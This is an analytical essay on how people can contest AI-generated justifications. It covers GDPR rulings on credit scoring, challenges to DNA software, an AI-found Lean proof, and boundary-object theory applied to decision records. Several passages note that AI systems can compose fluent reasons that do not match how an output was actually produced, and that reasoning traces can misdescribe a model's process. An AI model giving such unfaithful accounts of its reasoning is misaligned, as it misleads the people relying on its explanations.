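# Machine-generated justifications that experts, courts and the public can contest

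## What a machine-generated justification is and what it means to contest one

A machine-generated justification is the reasons and supporting material that an AI system supplies, or that people draw from its workings, to show that others should accept its output or let a decision based on it stand. Lenders give such justifications for credit scores, prosecutors for forensic matches, and mathematicians for computer-written proofs. Contesting a justification means challenging it before someone who can reject, change or discount the output or decision it supports. Lawyers, philosophers, computer scientists and mathematicians have worked on how people can do this, mostly separately and with different cases in mind.

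One such case began in Austria, when a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing only €10 a month because her credit standing was supposedly insufficient. The operator relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, according to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union. The legal commentary *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that her credit score was in fact good. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet Austria had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, by failing to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment.

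New Jersey prosecutors had DNA evidence against a defendant named Corey Pickett from TrueAllele, a program that calculates how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a particular person. According to Criminal Legal News, the program tied Pickett to a ski mask and two handguns and did not implicate his co-defendant in the mixture. Pickett's lawyers asked to see the source code, and in 2021 an appeal court ruled that an independent expert could examine it before the hearing on whether to admit the evidence (Harvard Cyberlaw Clinic, *Victory for Transparency in Probabilistic Genotyping Case*, 2021).

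On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof, made with the company's model Claude, ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge released no paper explaining its ideas in ordinary mathematical prose, as Landymore (2026) describes in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

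### Output, explanation and justification

The outputs here are a credit assessment, a statistic about a DNA mixture and a theorem. An explanation describes how or why a system produced its output, whether or not the output was right. A justification must show that the output should be accepted, or that the decision based on it should stand. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026), a study of what records of decisions must contain, makes the same distinction between how a decision arose and why it is acceptable.

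An explanation of a decision can easily fail to justify it. Suppose a lender refuses an applicant because her file contains court judgments against somebody else with the same name. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) lists this among ordinary data errors. A complete and accurate account of her low score would mention those judgments, which explain the refusal and are also her best argument for overturning it. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) discusses a similar case. An algorithm that considered personality tests screened out the job applicant Kyle Behm, and the lawsuit alleged that the tests led to the rejection of people with certain mental health conditions. If it is true that he would have got an interview with a better test score, that explains his rejection, but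 it is also part of the case against the employer.

Conversely, a good argument for a result may have played no part in producing it. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) adopts the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's view that the reasons people state are mostly composed afterwards and did not cause the behaviour. An AI system that writes fluent text can likewise compose reasons for a decision that another program made on quite different grounds. Faithfulness is the degree to which stated reasons match the factors that produced an output, and testing it requires separate experiments.

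How much faithfulness matters depends on what the justification supports. It hardly matters for a theorem. If every step in a proof of the Riemann hypothesis follows, the hypothesis is true, however Claude found the steps. Faithfulness matters much more for a government decision. American courts judge an agency on the grounds it gave when it acted and distrust reasons offered later, partly, as Brandes explains, to spare litigants from having to contest reasons that keep changing. An official who refuses a permit is exercising power, and the refusal has to rest on reasons the official actually had, so an argument constructed afterwards is close to worthless as a justification for it.

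Not all writers on the subject use the words this way. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023), which draws on legal scholarship, treats an explanation as one part of a justification, which must also show that the decision was right and just. Huang and Grote use "justification" only for the defence of using a model at all, across everyone it might judge, and use another term for challenges to individual decisions. Their narrower usage marks an important distinction. A bank may have excellent evidence that its model is accurate across a million applicants and still be unable to justify its decision to an applicant whose file is wrong. In the broader sense, evidence of the model's accuracy and reasons for an individual decision are both justifications, but they support different conclusions.

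A machine-learning model is a program that learns from example data how to turn inputs into outputs, rather than following a rule that a programmer wrote. A language model is a machine-learning model that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its reasoning trace is the step-by-step text it writes before its answer. A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ in the input for the result to change. In an example from Huang and Grote, a bank would have approved a loan if the applicant's income had been $5,000 higher. A feature attribution divides a model's result, measured against a chosen baseline, into amounts credited to each input. A formal proof is an argument written in a language with fixed rules, in enough detail that a computer can check each step. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner 2026) explains that in Lean, one such language, a small trusted program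 called the kernel checks the proof.

Counterfactuals and attributions are attempts at explanation. A formal proof is a justification, but it need not explain anything about the system that found it. The same is true of a validation study, which tests a system on cases with known answers to measure how often it errs. Reasoning traces are harder to classify because they read both as an argument for the answer and as an account of how the model reached it. A trace can give a sound argument for an answer while misdescribing how the model reached it.

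### Who can do something about a fault

Experts can reject or correct a finding, which gives them power over what their field believes but not the power to order anyone to act. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists the tests that the Riemann proof passed: all 175,187 modules of the code compiled, the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, and independently written checkers accepted the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities also used two separate tools to confirm that the theorem in Alpöge's code was the Riemann hypothesis as specialists had already stated it in Mathlib, the shared library of Lean mathematics, because a flawless proof of a subtly different statement would have been useless. If any of these checks had failed, mathematicians could have declined to accept the result.

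Courts can act on a challenge through orders, such as excluding evidence so that the jury never hears it, as Forensic Magazine's *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable* explains. In 2025, a Minnesota trial court excluded testimony about a DNA mixture said to come from five people because the laboratory's interpretation went beyond what its validation covered, according to Forensic Resource Counsel's *State v. Porter Memorandum and Order (MN 2025)*. Other challenges fail, as in March 2026, when a US federal appeals court found TrueAllele reliable enough for use at trial, the National Law Review's *DNA Software Meets the Daubert Standard According to the Third Circuit* (2026) reports. A court can also annul an official decision, sometimes solely because the reasons given for it are missing or inadequate. EU law treats this as a defect in itself, even if the decision was right.

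The people a decision affects have no power to exclude or annul, but they can demand that someone else reverse the decision. For certain automated decisions, the GDPR gives them the right to human intervention, to express their point of view and to contest the outcome. They and the wider public can also demand a change to the rule. The two demands require different information. In an example from Freiesleben and colleagues, a school accuses a student of using AI in an exam. She may deny it and produce her drafts. Or she may argue that the school should not punish AI use at all, or that it requires too little evidence and so accuses too many innocent students. Details of her own case help with the denial. For the other complaints she needs to know the school's policy and its error rate, and other students have as much stake in the answer as she does.

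The same material often has to serve all of these people, so sociologists' work on boundary objects (things that several communities use in different ways but recognise as the same thing) is relevant to its design. The people using the material may have different needs. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, point out that a decision-maker and the person judged may disagree about what counts as a useful justification. They also leave open whether an explanation good enough to help someone decide to complain is good enough for the review that follows.

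### What a contest needs

The scholar Mark Bovens, whom Brandes quotes, defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. So for a contest to work, the challenger needs access to the grounds, a standard to judge them by, someone obliged to answer, and a possible remedy. Bovens's wording does not mention a standard, but nobody can pass judgement without one. An organisation can give an explanation, even a true one, when any of these is missing.

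Lack of access to the grounds is the hardest failure to notice. Huang and Grote imagine a rejected job applicant, Kenji, who learns that one more year of experience would have got him hired. Suppose this is true, but he would also have been hired had he been white. Many counterfactuals can be true of the same decision, so an employer who chooses which to disclose can be truthful and still withhold the only one Kenji could use. A justification may also omit the grounds altogether. EU law requires online platforms to state their reasons when they restrict a user's content, and to file those statements in a public database. Brandes examined 25 of these statements, each from a different platform. Of these, 18 had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule; on a stricter reading, the number was 24. The exact count should not carry much weight, because the sample is small and a language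 model graded it, though Brandes checked the grading.

Some philosophers doubt that the grounds are needed. If a medical system recommends the right dose often enough, they argue, a doctor is justified in relying on it, and insisting on explanations may deprive patients of the more accurate tool. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, answers that a person can accept every fact in the file and still dispute the reasoning, and that performance figures don't help them do this. People can use those figures to challenge the system as a whole, but mistakes also occur in individual decisions. This reply seems right about contesting decisions, though it does not show that current explanation methods provide the missing reasons. Buijsman thinks they mostly do not, and would settle for arrangements in which a human can explain the final decision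 without referring to the opaque system that assisted.

The literature is most divided over the standard by which a decision should be judged. Suppose a bank approves a loan when the estimated probability of repayment exceeds some threshold, and it rejects an applicant who would have repaid but whose true probability of repayment, given her recorded details, is below that threshold. The bank has wronged her if the standard is whether she would repay, but treated her correctly if the standard is what her details warranted. Suppose also that an explanation shows that, around her case, asking for a *larger* loan raises the model's estimate, which seems absurd to her. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that such a conflict with the applicant's intuition, even when her intuition is correct, establishes at most that the model errs somewhere near her case. Her own rejection may still be right. They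 look instead for evidence that the bank would have to accept by its own principles: equally well-supported models that disagree about her, false data whose correction would change the decision, or relevant facts that were left out of the model.

Huang and Grote ask for less. They consider information sufficient to contest a decision if it shows a serious possibility of error and so should trigger a review, but they require a stronger case to overturn the decision. Much of the apparent disagreement between the two papers disappears when these standards are kept separate, because a counterfactual may justify a review without being enough to overturn the decision.

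An explanation of how DNA software reached its result is of little use without a standard for judging that result. Thompson (2023), in *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA*, describes a federal case in which two programs analysed the same item. Each reported a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the DNA results are under one hypothesis than under its rival. Both results favoured the hypothesis that the person had not contributed to the sample, one program's by a factor of 24 and TrueAllele's by between 1.2 million and 16.7 million. A judge could not work out which figure to trust from an accurate explanation of either calculation, and would need some measure of how each program performs on samples like this one.

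Someone must also be obliged to answer a challenge. In the Austrian case, the telephone operator refused the customer but Dun & Bradstreet held the logic behind the refusal, so the operator could truthfully say that the customer had failed a credit check and have nothing more to add. Buijsman describes the same problem inside a single organisation, where an official relied on an opaque system and nobody can say why it went wrong. Mathematicians have a norm against this, stated in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, that specific authors take responsibility for the correctness of their results. Meeting that norm is fairly easy for the Riemann proof, because anyone with enough computing power can rerun the checks, but explaining the proof is harder. Alpöge wrote that "I can't produce anything readable anyway," and the Lean and Mathlib communities left the new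 ideas for other mathematicians to explain.

The remedy is the easiest part to fake, because advice can look like one. A rejected applicant who is told that one more internship would have secured an interview learns how to do better next time. Researchers call this recourse, and it assumes the decision was correct. Someone who thinks the decision was wrong needs a person or body with the power to change it, and needs to know how to reach them. Brandes found that the EU's platform database has no field for that information, although the law requires platforms to give it directly to the affected user. Even a legal victory may not be enough. The Austrian customer already had a final judgment in her favour when the court responsible for enforcing it had to ask the EU court in Luxembourg what Dun & Bradstreet actually had to tell her.

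## Making one record usable by communities that disagree

The best-known account of how people with different aims can share the same material is *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (Star and Griesemer, 1989). It reconstructs the early decades of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at the University of California, Berkeley, from letters, field notebooks and archives. Scientists, amateur collectors, trappers, a wealthy patron and university officials built the museum's collection together, although they wanted different things from it. Star and Griesemer concluded that "consensus is not necessary for cooperation".

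### The Berkeley museum

Annie Alexander, heir to a Hawaiian shipping and sugar fortune and a dedicated amateur naturalist, founded the museum in 1908 and paid for its building, staff and expeditions. She saw California's wildlife disappearing and wanted to preserve a record of it. Her director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted a theory of how changing environments drive evolution, so he needed detailed data, gathered over many years, on which species lived where. The collectors enjoyed the expeditions and hoped that science would make their conservation work more credible. The trappers wanted money, and Alexander complained that it was almost impossible to persuade one to kill an animal without hitting it on the head, which broke the skull. University officials valued the museum for the funds and prestige it brought them.

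A preserved animal could satisfy all these people. The trapper had sold it, the collector had saved a piece of California, and Grinnell had evidence that a species lived in a certain place on a certain date. The animals were boundary objects in Star and Griesemer's sense, and nobody had to accept anyone else's view of what they were for.

This freedom depended on strict rules. Grinnell had collectors record the habitat and time of capture in a standard notebook, number everything from an expedition in a single series, and write full notes even when the information seemed unimportant, because nobody could predict what later researchers would need. One zoologist told Star and Griesemer that a specimen without a label is "just dead meat". The rules specified how to collect but not why, so collectors could follow them without knowing any evolutionary theory, let alone agreeing with Grinnell's.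 They also had to be simple enough to follow while camping in the wilderness.

Star and Griesemer credit the museum's success equally to these standardised methods and to boundary objects. Lee (2007) points out in *Boundary Negotiating Artifacts* that later writers mostly took up the boundary objects and neglected the methods. Designers of records of AI decisions could easily make the same mistake by putting much effort into explanations for different audiences and very little into deciding what staff must write down and when.

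### Four types of shared object

Star and Griesemer found four types of boundary object at the museum, and each has a plausible counterpart in AI. One type, the repository, is an indexed collection, such as a library, from which people can take what they need without first agreeing on a purpose. A lender's log of all its automated decisions could work this way, with an applicant looking up one entry and an auditor perhaps analysing a hundred thousand.

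An ideal type is a simplified description that fits no particular case exactly and is useful because it is vague. The concept of a species is one example, since no individual animal matches it in every detail. A diagram of how a credit model turns an application into a score would be another. It could help an applicant understand the system but not what happened to her own application, so she could not contest a refusal with the diagram alone.

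Coincident boundaries are shared outlines that different groups fill with different contents. The collectors' maps of California showed campsites and trails. The biologists' maps had the same state border but divided the land into ecological "life zones". For an AI system, the outline could be a single decision, identified by a case number, a time and a software version. An engineer's file on it would hold test results and a lawyer's would hold statutes, but both people could be certain they were discussing the same event. The version number matters because a developer can replace a model overnight.

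Standardised forms let scattered people send each other comparable information, as museum collectors did by filling one in for each animal. The equivalent for machine-generated justifications is a common reasons form, on which every decision-maker must state the outcome, the rule applied, the data used and how to challenge the decision. The EU's database of platforms' content restrictions combines such a form with a repository, but Brandes found explanations missing from it, so requiring a form does not guarantee that reasons are given.

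### A layered record for one refusal

Star and Griesemer describe boundary objects as "weakly structured in common use" and say they become strongly structured when one group works with them. This suggests that designers should fix a small common core and let each community arrange further material around it. The core should be exact, and it should be small because every compulsory field reflects somebody's opinion about what matters.

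In the earlier example, a loan applicant's file contains court judgments against somebody else with the same name. The core of her record would give the case number, date and outcome, the model version, her score and the threshold, and every piece of data behind the score with its source. It would also name the office responsible for the decision and say where to challenge it. Item 7 in the data might read "two court judgments, public register, matched by name only", and different people could build on that item as follows.

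| Who uses the record | Material added around item 7 | Challenge it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant | A plain statement of the item, instructions for disputing it, her proof of identity | The judgments are not hers |
| A credit-scoring expert | The matching procedure, its measured error rate, her score recalculated without the item | Matching by name picks out the wrong person too often |
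| A court | The legal rule, the reasons the lender gave at the time, the name of any employee who reviewed them | The lender was not entitled to rely on a name alone |
| A consumer group or regulator | The number of refusals that rested on name-only matches, and who received them | The lender should abandon the practice |

Everyone refers to item 7 by its number, so the lender cannot answer a complaint about the judgments by discussing the applicant's income. The lender also cannot rewrite the core after the decision. It can add a dated correction, but the original entry stays visible, so readers can see which reasons the lender thought of later. If the lender is allowed to keep part of the model secret and disclose it only to a court in confidence, it would still have to list the withheld material in the core, so that the applicant knows it exists and can ask the court to examine it.

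The expert's material would be the most expensive to produce, but much of it is the same for every applicant. A lender could measure the error rate of its matching procedure once per version of the system and attach the result to every record.

There is a case for giving up on a single record. In *Lessons from Clinical Communications for Explainable AI*, Menon, Abba Omar and colleagues advise developers to consider several explanations for different users instead of one comprehensive one. Their model is informed consent to medical treatment, for which hospitals standardise the forms while doctors learn to adapt the conversation to the patient. A layered record is compatible with this advice, and its core guards against the main danger, that separate explanations of one decision may contradict each other without anybody noticing. Menon and colleagues also warn that any rule about explanations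 may lead to bare-minimum compliance, and a core of compulsory fields carries that risk.

### How people explain AI to each other

Studies of AI explanations give some idea of how such a record might fare. In *Machine Learning Explanations as Boundary Objects*, Ayobi, Stawarz and colleagues (2021) studied a project in which people with type 1 diabetes helped design software for managing their condition. After AI researchers explained machine learning to the patients at a workshop, Ayobi and colleagues interviewed eight of the patients and six researchers. They classed the workshop's explanations as ideal types. One explanation compared reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards, to training a dog with cookies. A patient later used the dog comparison to argue that users should be able to tell the software not to learn a false pattern. Another remarked that cookies are hardly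 a reward for diabetics. Patients were dissatisfied with a graph that marked unusual blood glucose readings, because they wanted to know why the readings were unusual and could often explain a high one themselves.

So a loose analogy helped at least one patient object to a design. But the explanations were about machine learning in general, and nobody at the workshop had been harmed by a decision. Ayobi and colleagues also did not try to measure how well the explanations worked, and some of their interviewees were co-authors.

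*AI Explanations as Boundary Objects* (2026), a workshop paper about how people communicate medical diagnoses, starts from the fact that an AI-informed decision passes between people with unequal knowledge, authority and stakes. Designers often fit an explanation to one of these groups, and its meaning is lost when it reaches another. The paper recommends that the groups develop a vocabulary together, negotiate explanations repeatedly and keep overseeing them. It proposes judging the results by how closely people's interpretations align, how much translating they have to do and how well they can contest the decision. These proposals are sensible but untested. However, the paper calls this process "consensus-building", and the Berkeley museum managed without consensus. Doctor and patient should probably agree on what "high risk" means, but a patient who disputes the diagnosis needs a record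 that remains useful even when they cannot agree on anything else.

Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025), in *Two Means to an End Goal*, asked 14 European experts on AI regulation to sort 40 cards, each naming a way to explain or contest AI decisions. The experts often put the explanation cards in a single group but split the contestation cards into groups such as appeals, data correction, audits and court remedies. Several did not know the research on "contestability", and one said they used the word "redress". If specialists in the same field lack a common vocabulary, a request for "grounds for contestation" on a form will puzzle many of the people who have to fill it in.

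The experts then discussed a model that the French family benefits agency uses to predict welfare fraud. The model covers 13 million households, and the agency selects 100,000 of them a year for detailed investigation. When asked to advise an imaginary claimant the model had flagged, one expert said "she doesn't stand a chance", because the indicators were biased against people like her and she could hardly change them. Schmude and colleagues distinguish descriptive explainability, which concerns how a system works, from normative explainability, which concerns the reasons and norms behind its decisions and its use. A claimant who disagrees with the policy needs the normative kind. Schmude and colleagues also distinguish individual challenges from collective ones, and courts from other channels such as ombudspersons. When an agency has followed all its own rules, an individual complaint may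 fail, but a campaign or class action against the pattern of decisions may still succeed.

The core of the layered record should therefore identify the policy behind a decision as well as the data, and its fields should be uniform enough for a campaign group to count them across thousands of cases. Some of the experts worried that an agency that did all this properly would receive more complaints than it could handle. The study cannot establish whether this would happen, because it is based on the opinions of 14 specialists and includes no interviews with claimants.

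The most troubling evidence comes from workplaces. Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić (2025), in *‘Let Me Explain’*, compared a German bank, a plant-breeding company and the recruitment department of a consumer goods firm. In all three, management had handed decisions to AI tools that staff could not easily overrule but still had to explain. The researchers observed staff for about 31 days at the bank and 170 or more at each of the others, and interviewed both staff and the people they served.

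The bank's system produced a page of reasons with each refused loan. Loan consultants often found these reasons baffling, such as an "unstable financial situation" for a customer with an above-average income and no debts. The consultants feared that customers would see them as redundant, so they turned the screen away and gave reasons of their own, such as a new income threshold or a bad credit history. One customer replied that he had no outstanding debts, and the consultant insisted that there must be an entry he didn't know about. A customer who then tried to correct his credit history would have been contesting a reason the consultant had made up. Most customers didn't argue, and some thought of trying another bank.

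The seed sorters at the plant company began in the same way, blaming a rejected batch on its colour whether or not the machine had. But they dealt with the same supply chain managers week after week, and the managers complained that "colour" did not help them decide where to ship the seed. So the sorters studied the machine's images, worked out which features predicted poor growth, and began reviewing the images with the managers at weekly meetings. These images come closest to Star and Griesemer's boundary objects, since the sorters used them to judge seed and the managers used them to plan deliveries. The managers also used the sorters' explanations to dismiss buyers' complaints and sometimes to refuse refunds. *The Boundaries of Boundary Objects (cont'd.)*, a university guide to the concept, cautions that an object which connects two communities may fail to connect them with a third. Here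 it seems to have strengthened the sorters and managers against the buyers.

Mayer and colleagues measure success by whether clients accept the decisions and the experts keep their authority. Neither shows that the explanations were true, and greater acceptance may mean that fewer people challenge bad decisions. Their findings show, however, that a truthful page of reasons is useless if it reaches only an employee with a motive to hide it. The lender should therefore send the core of the record straight to the applicant. Even that would not have been enough at the bank, because the page only approximated how the model reached its decision.

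### When the parties are opponents

Star and Griesemer set out to explain cooperation, but their account largely applies to contests too, even though one side usually wins at the other's expense. Opponents in court disagree about the outcome but still need to refer to the same exhibits. In the federal DNA case where two programs gave very different figures, the judge could compare them because both programs had analysed the same item. Similarly, a common core only requires a lender and an applicant to refer to the same things. The harder problem is that the side writing the record knows the other will use it against them, and so has a reason to leave things out.

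Star (2010), in *This is Not a Boundary Object*, objected that people had stretched the concept too far. Later work had concentrated on interpretive flexibility, meaning that different groups can read one object in different ways. It had neglected the working arrangements around the object, and had confused flexibility with the movement back and forth between the loose common version and each group's tailored one. Different readings are easy to find. Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024), in *The Who in XAI*, found that a background in AI influences how people interpret the same explanation. Such differences help no one unless the readers can act on them. In the layered record, the movement Star describes would consist of corrections. Once the applicant proves that the judgments belong to someone else, the lender has to mark item 7 as false in the core, so that the expert, the court and the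 regulator all see the correction instead of working from separate files.

Star also warned that boundary objects are not useful at every scale. One record for one loan decision seems manageable, but a universal form for loans, DNA matches and mathematical proofs would have too little in its common core for anyone to contest anything with it.

Lee objects that boundary objects presuppose settled standards. Lee spent a year with a team designing a museum exhibition, whose members came from different professions and had no such standards. They used what Lee calls boundary negotiating artifacts, which can establish or upset the working rules. Lee's case resembles much of AI more closely than the Berkeley museum does. Lenders refuse loans every day and could settle on a form fairly soon, but when prosecutors first bring a new kind of forensic software to trial, the parties will argue about what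 its record should contain as well as what it proves. Lee expects the two kinds of object to lie on a continuum from routine to non-routine work, so a disputed draft may in time become an ordinary form. Until then, a challenger should be able to object to a missing field as well as a wrong entry.

In *The politics of boundary objects*, Huvila (2011) studies archaeological reports that pass between communities with conflicting interests and argues that such documents are a means of gaining authority over other groups. Mayer and colleagues' observations of recruiters support this. Senior managers had asked the recruiters whether a personality score of 59 was good or bad, so the recruiters spent four months with developers adding explanations and benchmarks to the AI tool's reports. The recruiters chose which high- and low-performing employees to compare candidates with and presented the result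 as the tool's neutral output. A manager who questioned a candidate's score would be unlikely to think of questioning the comparison group.

Star and Griesemer were aware of the problem. They admit that their account favours the museum's managers, whose papers the university had kept in its central archives, and in a footnote they thank a referee for raising the importance of conflict and authority. But they maintain that rules which impose one group's vision on the rest "are sure to fail". That was probably true in Berkeley, where Grinnell had to keep his rules tolerable to both the collectors, who could stay at home, and the trappers, who could sell their skins elsewhere, because he needed them. But a lender needs nothing from an applicant it has refused, and a welfare claimant cannot take her claim to a competing agency. Rules that ignore such people can last for decades unless someone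 with power over the lender or the agency decides what the core must contain and penalises those who leave it blank.

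## Establishing what explanation data protection law and the AI Act demand

In the European Union, the GDPR and the AI Act determine much of what lenders and agencies must tell the people they make decisions about. The GDPR, which took effect in 2018, covers decisions that rely on personal data. The AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose, and its Article 86 contains a separate right to an explanation. Both laws could help the Austrian phone customer or the refused loan applicant. Neither helps mathematicians, since a proof contains no personal data. A separate EU directive governs the data that police and prosecutors use in criminal cases.

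### The text of the GDPR

In the GDPR, the data subject is the person the data are about, and the controller is the body that decides how and why to process the data. Four articles and one recital are relevant to explanation. A recital is an introductory paragraph that helps courts interpret the law but imposes no duty by itself.

| Passage | When it applies | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | The controller collects data from the person herself | At that moment, notice of any automated decision-making, "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the envisaged consequences |
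| Article 14 | The controller gets the data from someone else, as credit agencies often do | The same information, normally within a month |
| Article 15 | The person asks, before or after a decision | The same information and a copy of her data, normally within a month |
| Article 22 | A solely automated decision has legal or similarly significant effects on her | A right not to be subject to the decision, with exceptions and safeguards |
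| Recital 71 | A court interprets these rights | A statement that the safeguards should include an explanation of the decision |

Article 22 permits automated decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. A controller that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards. Only recital 71, not Article 22 itself, mentions an explanation among the safeguards.

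The word "solely" in Article 22 excludes many decisions. If a bank employee considers an application properly and could approve it against the software's advice, Article 22 does not apply, however much the software's score influenced her. The bank then has no duty to describe the software's logic either, because Articles 13 to 15 require that description "at least" for decisions covered by Article 22 and leave it optional elsewhere. The applicant can still get a copy of their data and have errors corrected. To prevent evasion, the EU's data protection authorities adopted guidelines in 2018 that count human involvement only when the person has the authority and competence to change the result.

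### The dispute over a right to explanation

Scholars disagreed about whether these passages gave people a right to an explanation of decisions made about them. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017) that they did not. Lawmakers had considered putting such a right in the binding text but left it in a recital. Articles 13 and 14 require controllers to supply information when they obtain the data, usually before any decision exists, and Article 15 repeats their wording. Wachter and colleagues concluded that controllers owed people only a general description of how the system worked.

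Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that information must be meaningful to the data subject, who is seldom a programmer, and must at least help her exercise her rights. They also doubted that explaining the system could be neatly separated from explaining the decision. If a model always gives the same output for the same input, a person who knows its full logic and her own data can work out why it refused her.

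Wachter and colleagues made the stronger argument about legislative history, but their reading of the law would let a bank send every customer the same leaflet. An applicant whose file contains a stranger's court judgments would learn that the bank considers court judgments, but not why it refused her.

### When a credit score counts as a decision

Credit agencies could also avoid explaining themselves by denying that they made decisions. SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, did this when a woman asked about her score after a lender refused her a loan. It told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. SCHUFA said that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions, which left her, like the Austrian phone customer, with nobody to ask for an explanation.

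The EU's Court of Justice closed this gap in December 2023 (case C-634/21). It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. It also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not the person objects.

The law is unsettled on how heavily a lender must rely on the score for Article 22 to apply, and the applicant cannot easily argue the point because she cannot see how the lender used the score. The refusals at the German bank that Mayer and colleagues studied would probably count as automated, because staff could not easily overrule the software. A lender whose staff often depart from the score would have a good case that Article 22 does not apply.

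### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The Austrian customer, whom the courts call CK, first complained to the national data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet Austria to disclose the logic of her assessment. The company challenged the order, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more. It had already given her a score and a statement that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting". *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in case C-203/22, notes that this information showed CK to have very good credit, although the profile behind the refusal had rated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

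CK won in Austria's Federal Administrative Court in October 2019. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce that decision, then refused to do so on the ground that the company had told her enough, although the company had told her nothing new since the decision. She sued again, and the Vienna Administrative Court appointed an expert to specify what the company owed her. The expert's minimum was:

- the personal data behind each factor in the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
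- the mathematical formula that produced the score;
- the value the company gave her for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted the company to list the scores that the same calculation had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check whether the other disclosures were accurate.

An invented example shows why the expert asked for so much. Suppose a company gives an applicant 30 points for her age, 20 for her neighbourhood and 70 for her three years at the same address. It weights the factors equally, so her score is (30 + 20 + 70) ÷ 3 = 40, and the pass mark is 50. If she knew only that the weighting was equal, she would know to divide by three but not what to add up. She could see from the individual values that her neighbourhood hurt her most. If she also learned from the intervals that five years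 at one address earns 100 points, she could calculate that two more years would have brought her to exactly 50. The company could still have made up a table that happens to produce 40, so she would need to check it against other people's results. If it also predicted their scores from their data, it would probably be genuine.

#### What the Court decided

The Court ruled on 27 February 2025 that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism works and of the result it produced. Even if the system is complex, the controller must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a concise and intelligible form, so that the person understands which of her data the system used and how.

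Selbst and Powles were therefore right on the main point. Much like them, the Court reasoned from the purpose of the information, which is to let people express their views on a decision and contest it. It also interpreted the binding words of Article 15 in light of recital 71, which Wachter and colleagues had considered too weak to create a right.

The Court did not adopt the expert's list. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step is an adequate explanation, because most people could not follow it. The Court suggested that the Austrian court might accept a statement of how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, which has its own weaknesses as grounds for a challenge. In the invented example, the company might need to disclose only that two more years at the same address would have been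 enough. The applicant would not learn that her neighbourhood had lowered her score more than anything else, which may be what she most wants to dispute.

CK was refused despite her good score. If the company had withheld the profile it actually supplied to the phone operator, CK could demand it as part of her own data. The company also had to explain why that profile differed from the score it had given her.

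#### Trade secrets

A controller cannot decide for itself that trade secrecy outweighs the right to an explanation. It must give the material it wants to protect to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies if an explanation would reveal other people's data. The Court held that the GDPR rules out an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business or trade secret, because the interests must be weighed case by case.

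A judge may disclose all or part of the protected material to the other side, but only as far as an effective remedy requires. The Vienna court had also asked what rights CK would have if the authority saw more than she did, and the ruling sets no minimum. The EU's trade secrets directive offers one possible model. In litigation over trade secrets, it lets judges restrict confidential documents to a small group that must include at least one person from each party and the parties' lawyers. The Court quoted that rule but did not extend it to people in CK's position, so a national court might examine her file without her. She would then have to rely on that court to notice anything she would have noticed herself.

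#### What the data subject still cannot verify

The Vienna court asked whether the information must be detailed enough for CK to check that the decision was based on it. It warned that otherwise any controller could supply false information and the right would be useless. The Court of Justice answered that the explanation must describe what the controller actually did. That makes a false explanation unlawful but doesn't give CK a way to recognise one. She can check her own data for mistakes under the general right of access, but she has no automatic right to the formula, her value for each factor or the comparison scores.

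CK caught the discrepancy only because the company's account so plainly contradicted the refusal. If it had sent her a low score and a plausible story about her address, she would have had little reason to doubt it. A data protection authority can investigate further, because the GDPR empowers it to demand all the information it needs, and it could have an expert rerun the system on her data. The ruling requires the authority or court to decide how much she may see, but it does not oblige anyone to run that test to check whether the explanation is true.

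CK's dispute went back to Vienna because the Court of Justice of the European Union interprets EU law for national courts but does not decide their cases. By then, more than five years had passed since she first won.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act covers many decisions that fall outside the GDPR's rules on automated decisions because they are not based solely on automated processing. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system, even if an employee had the final say. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she must believe that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She may then demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

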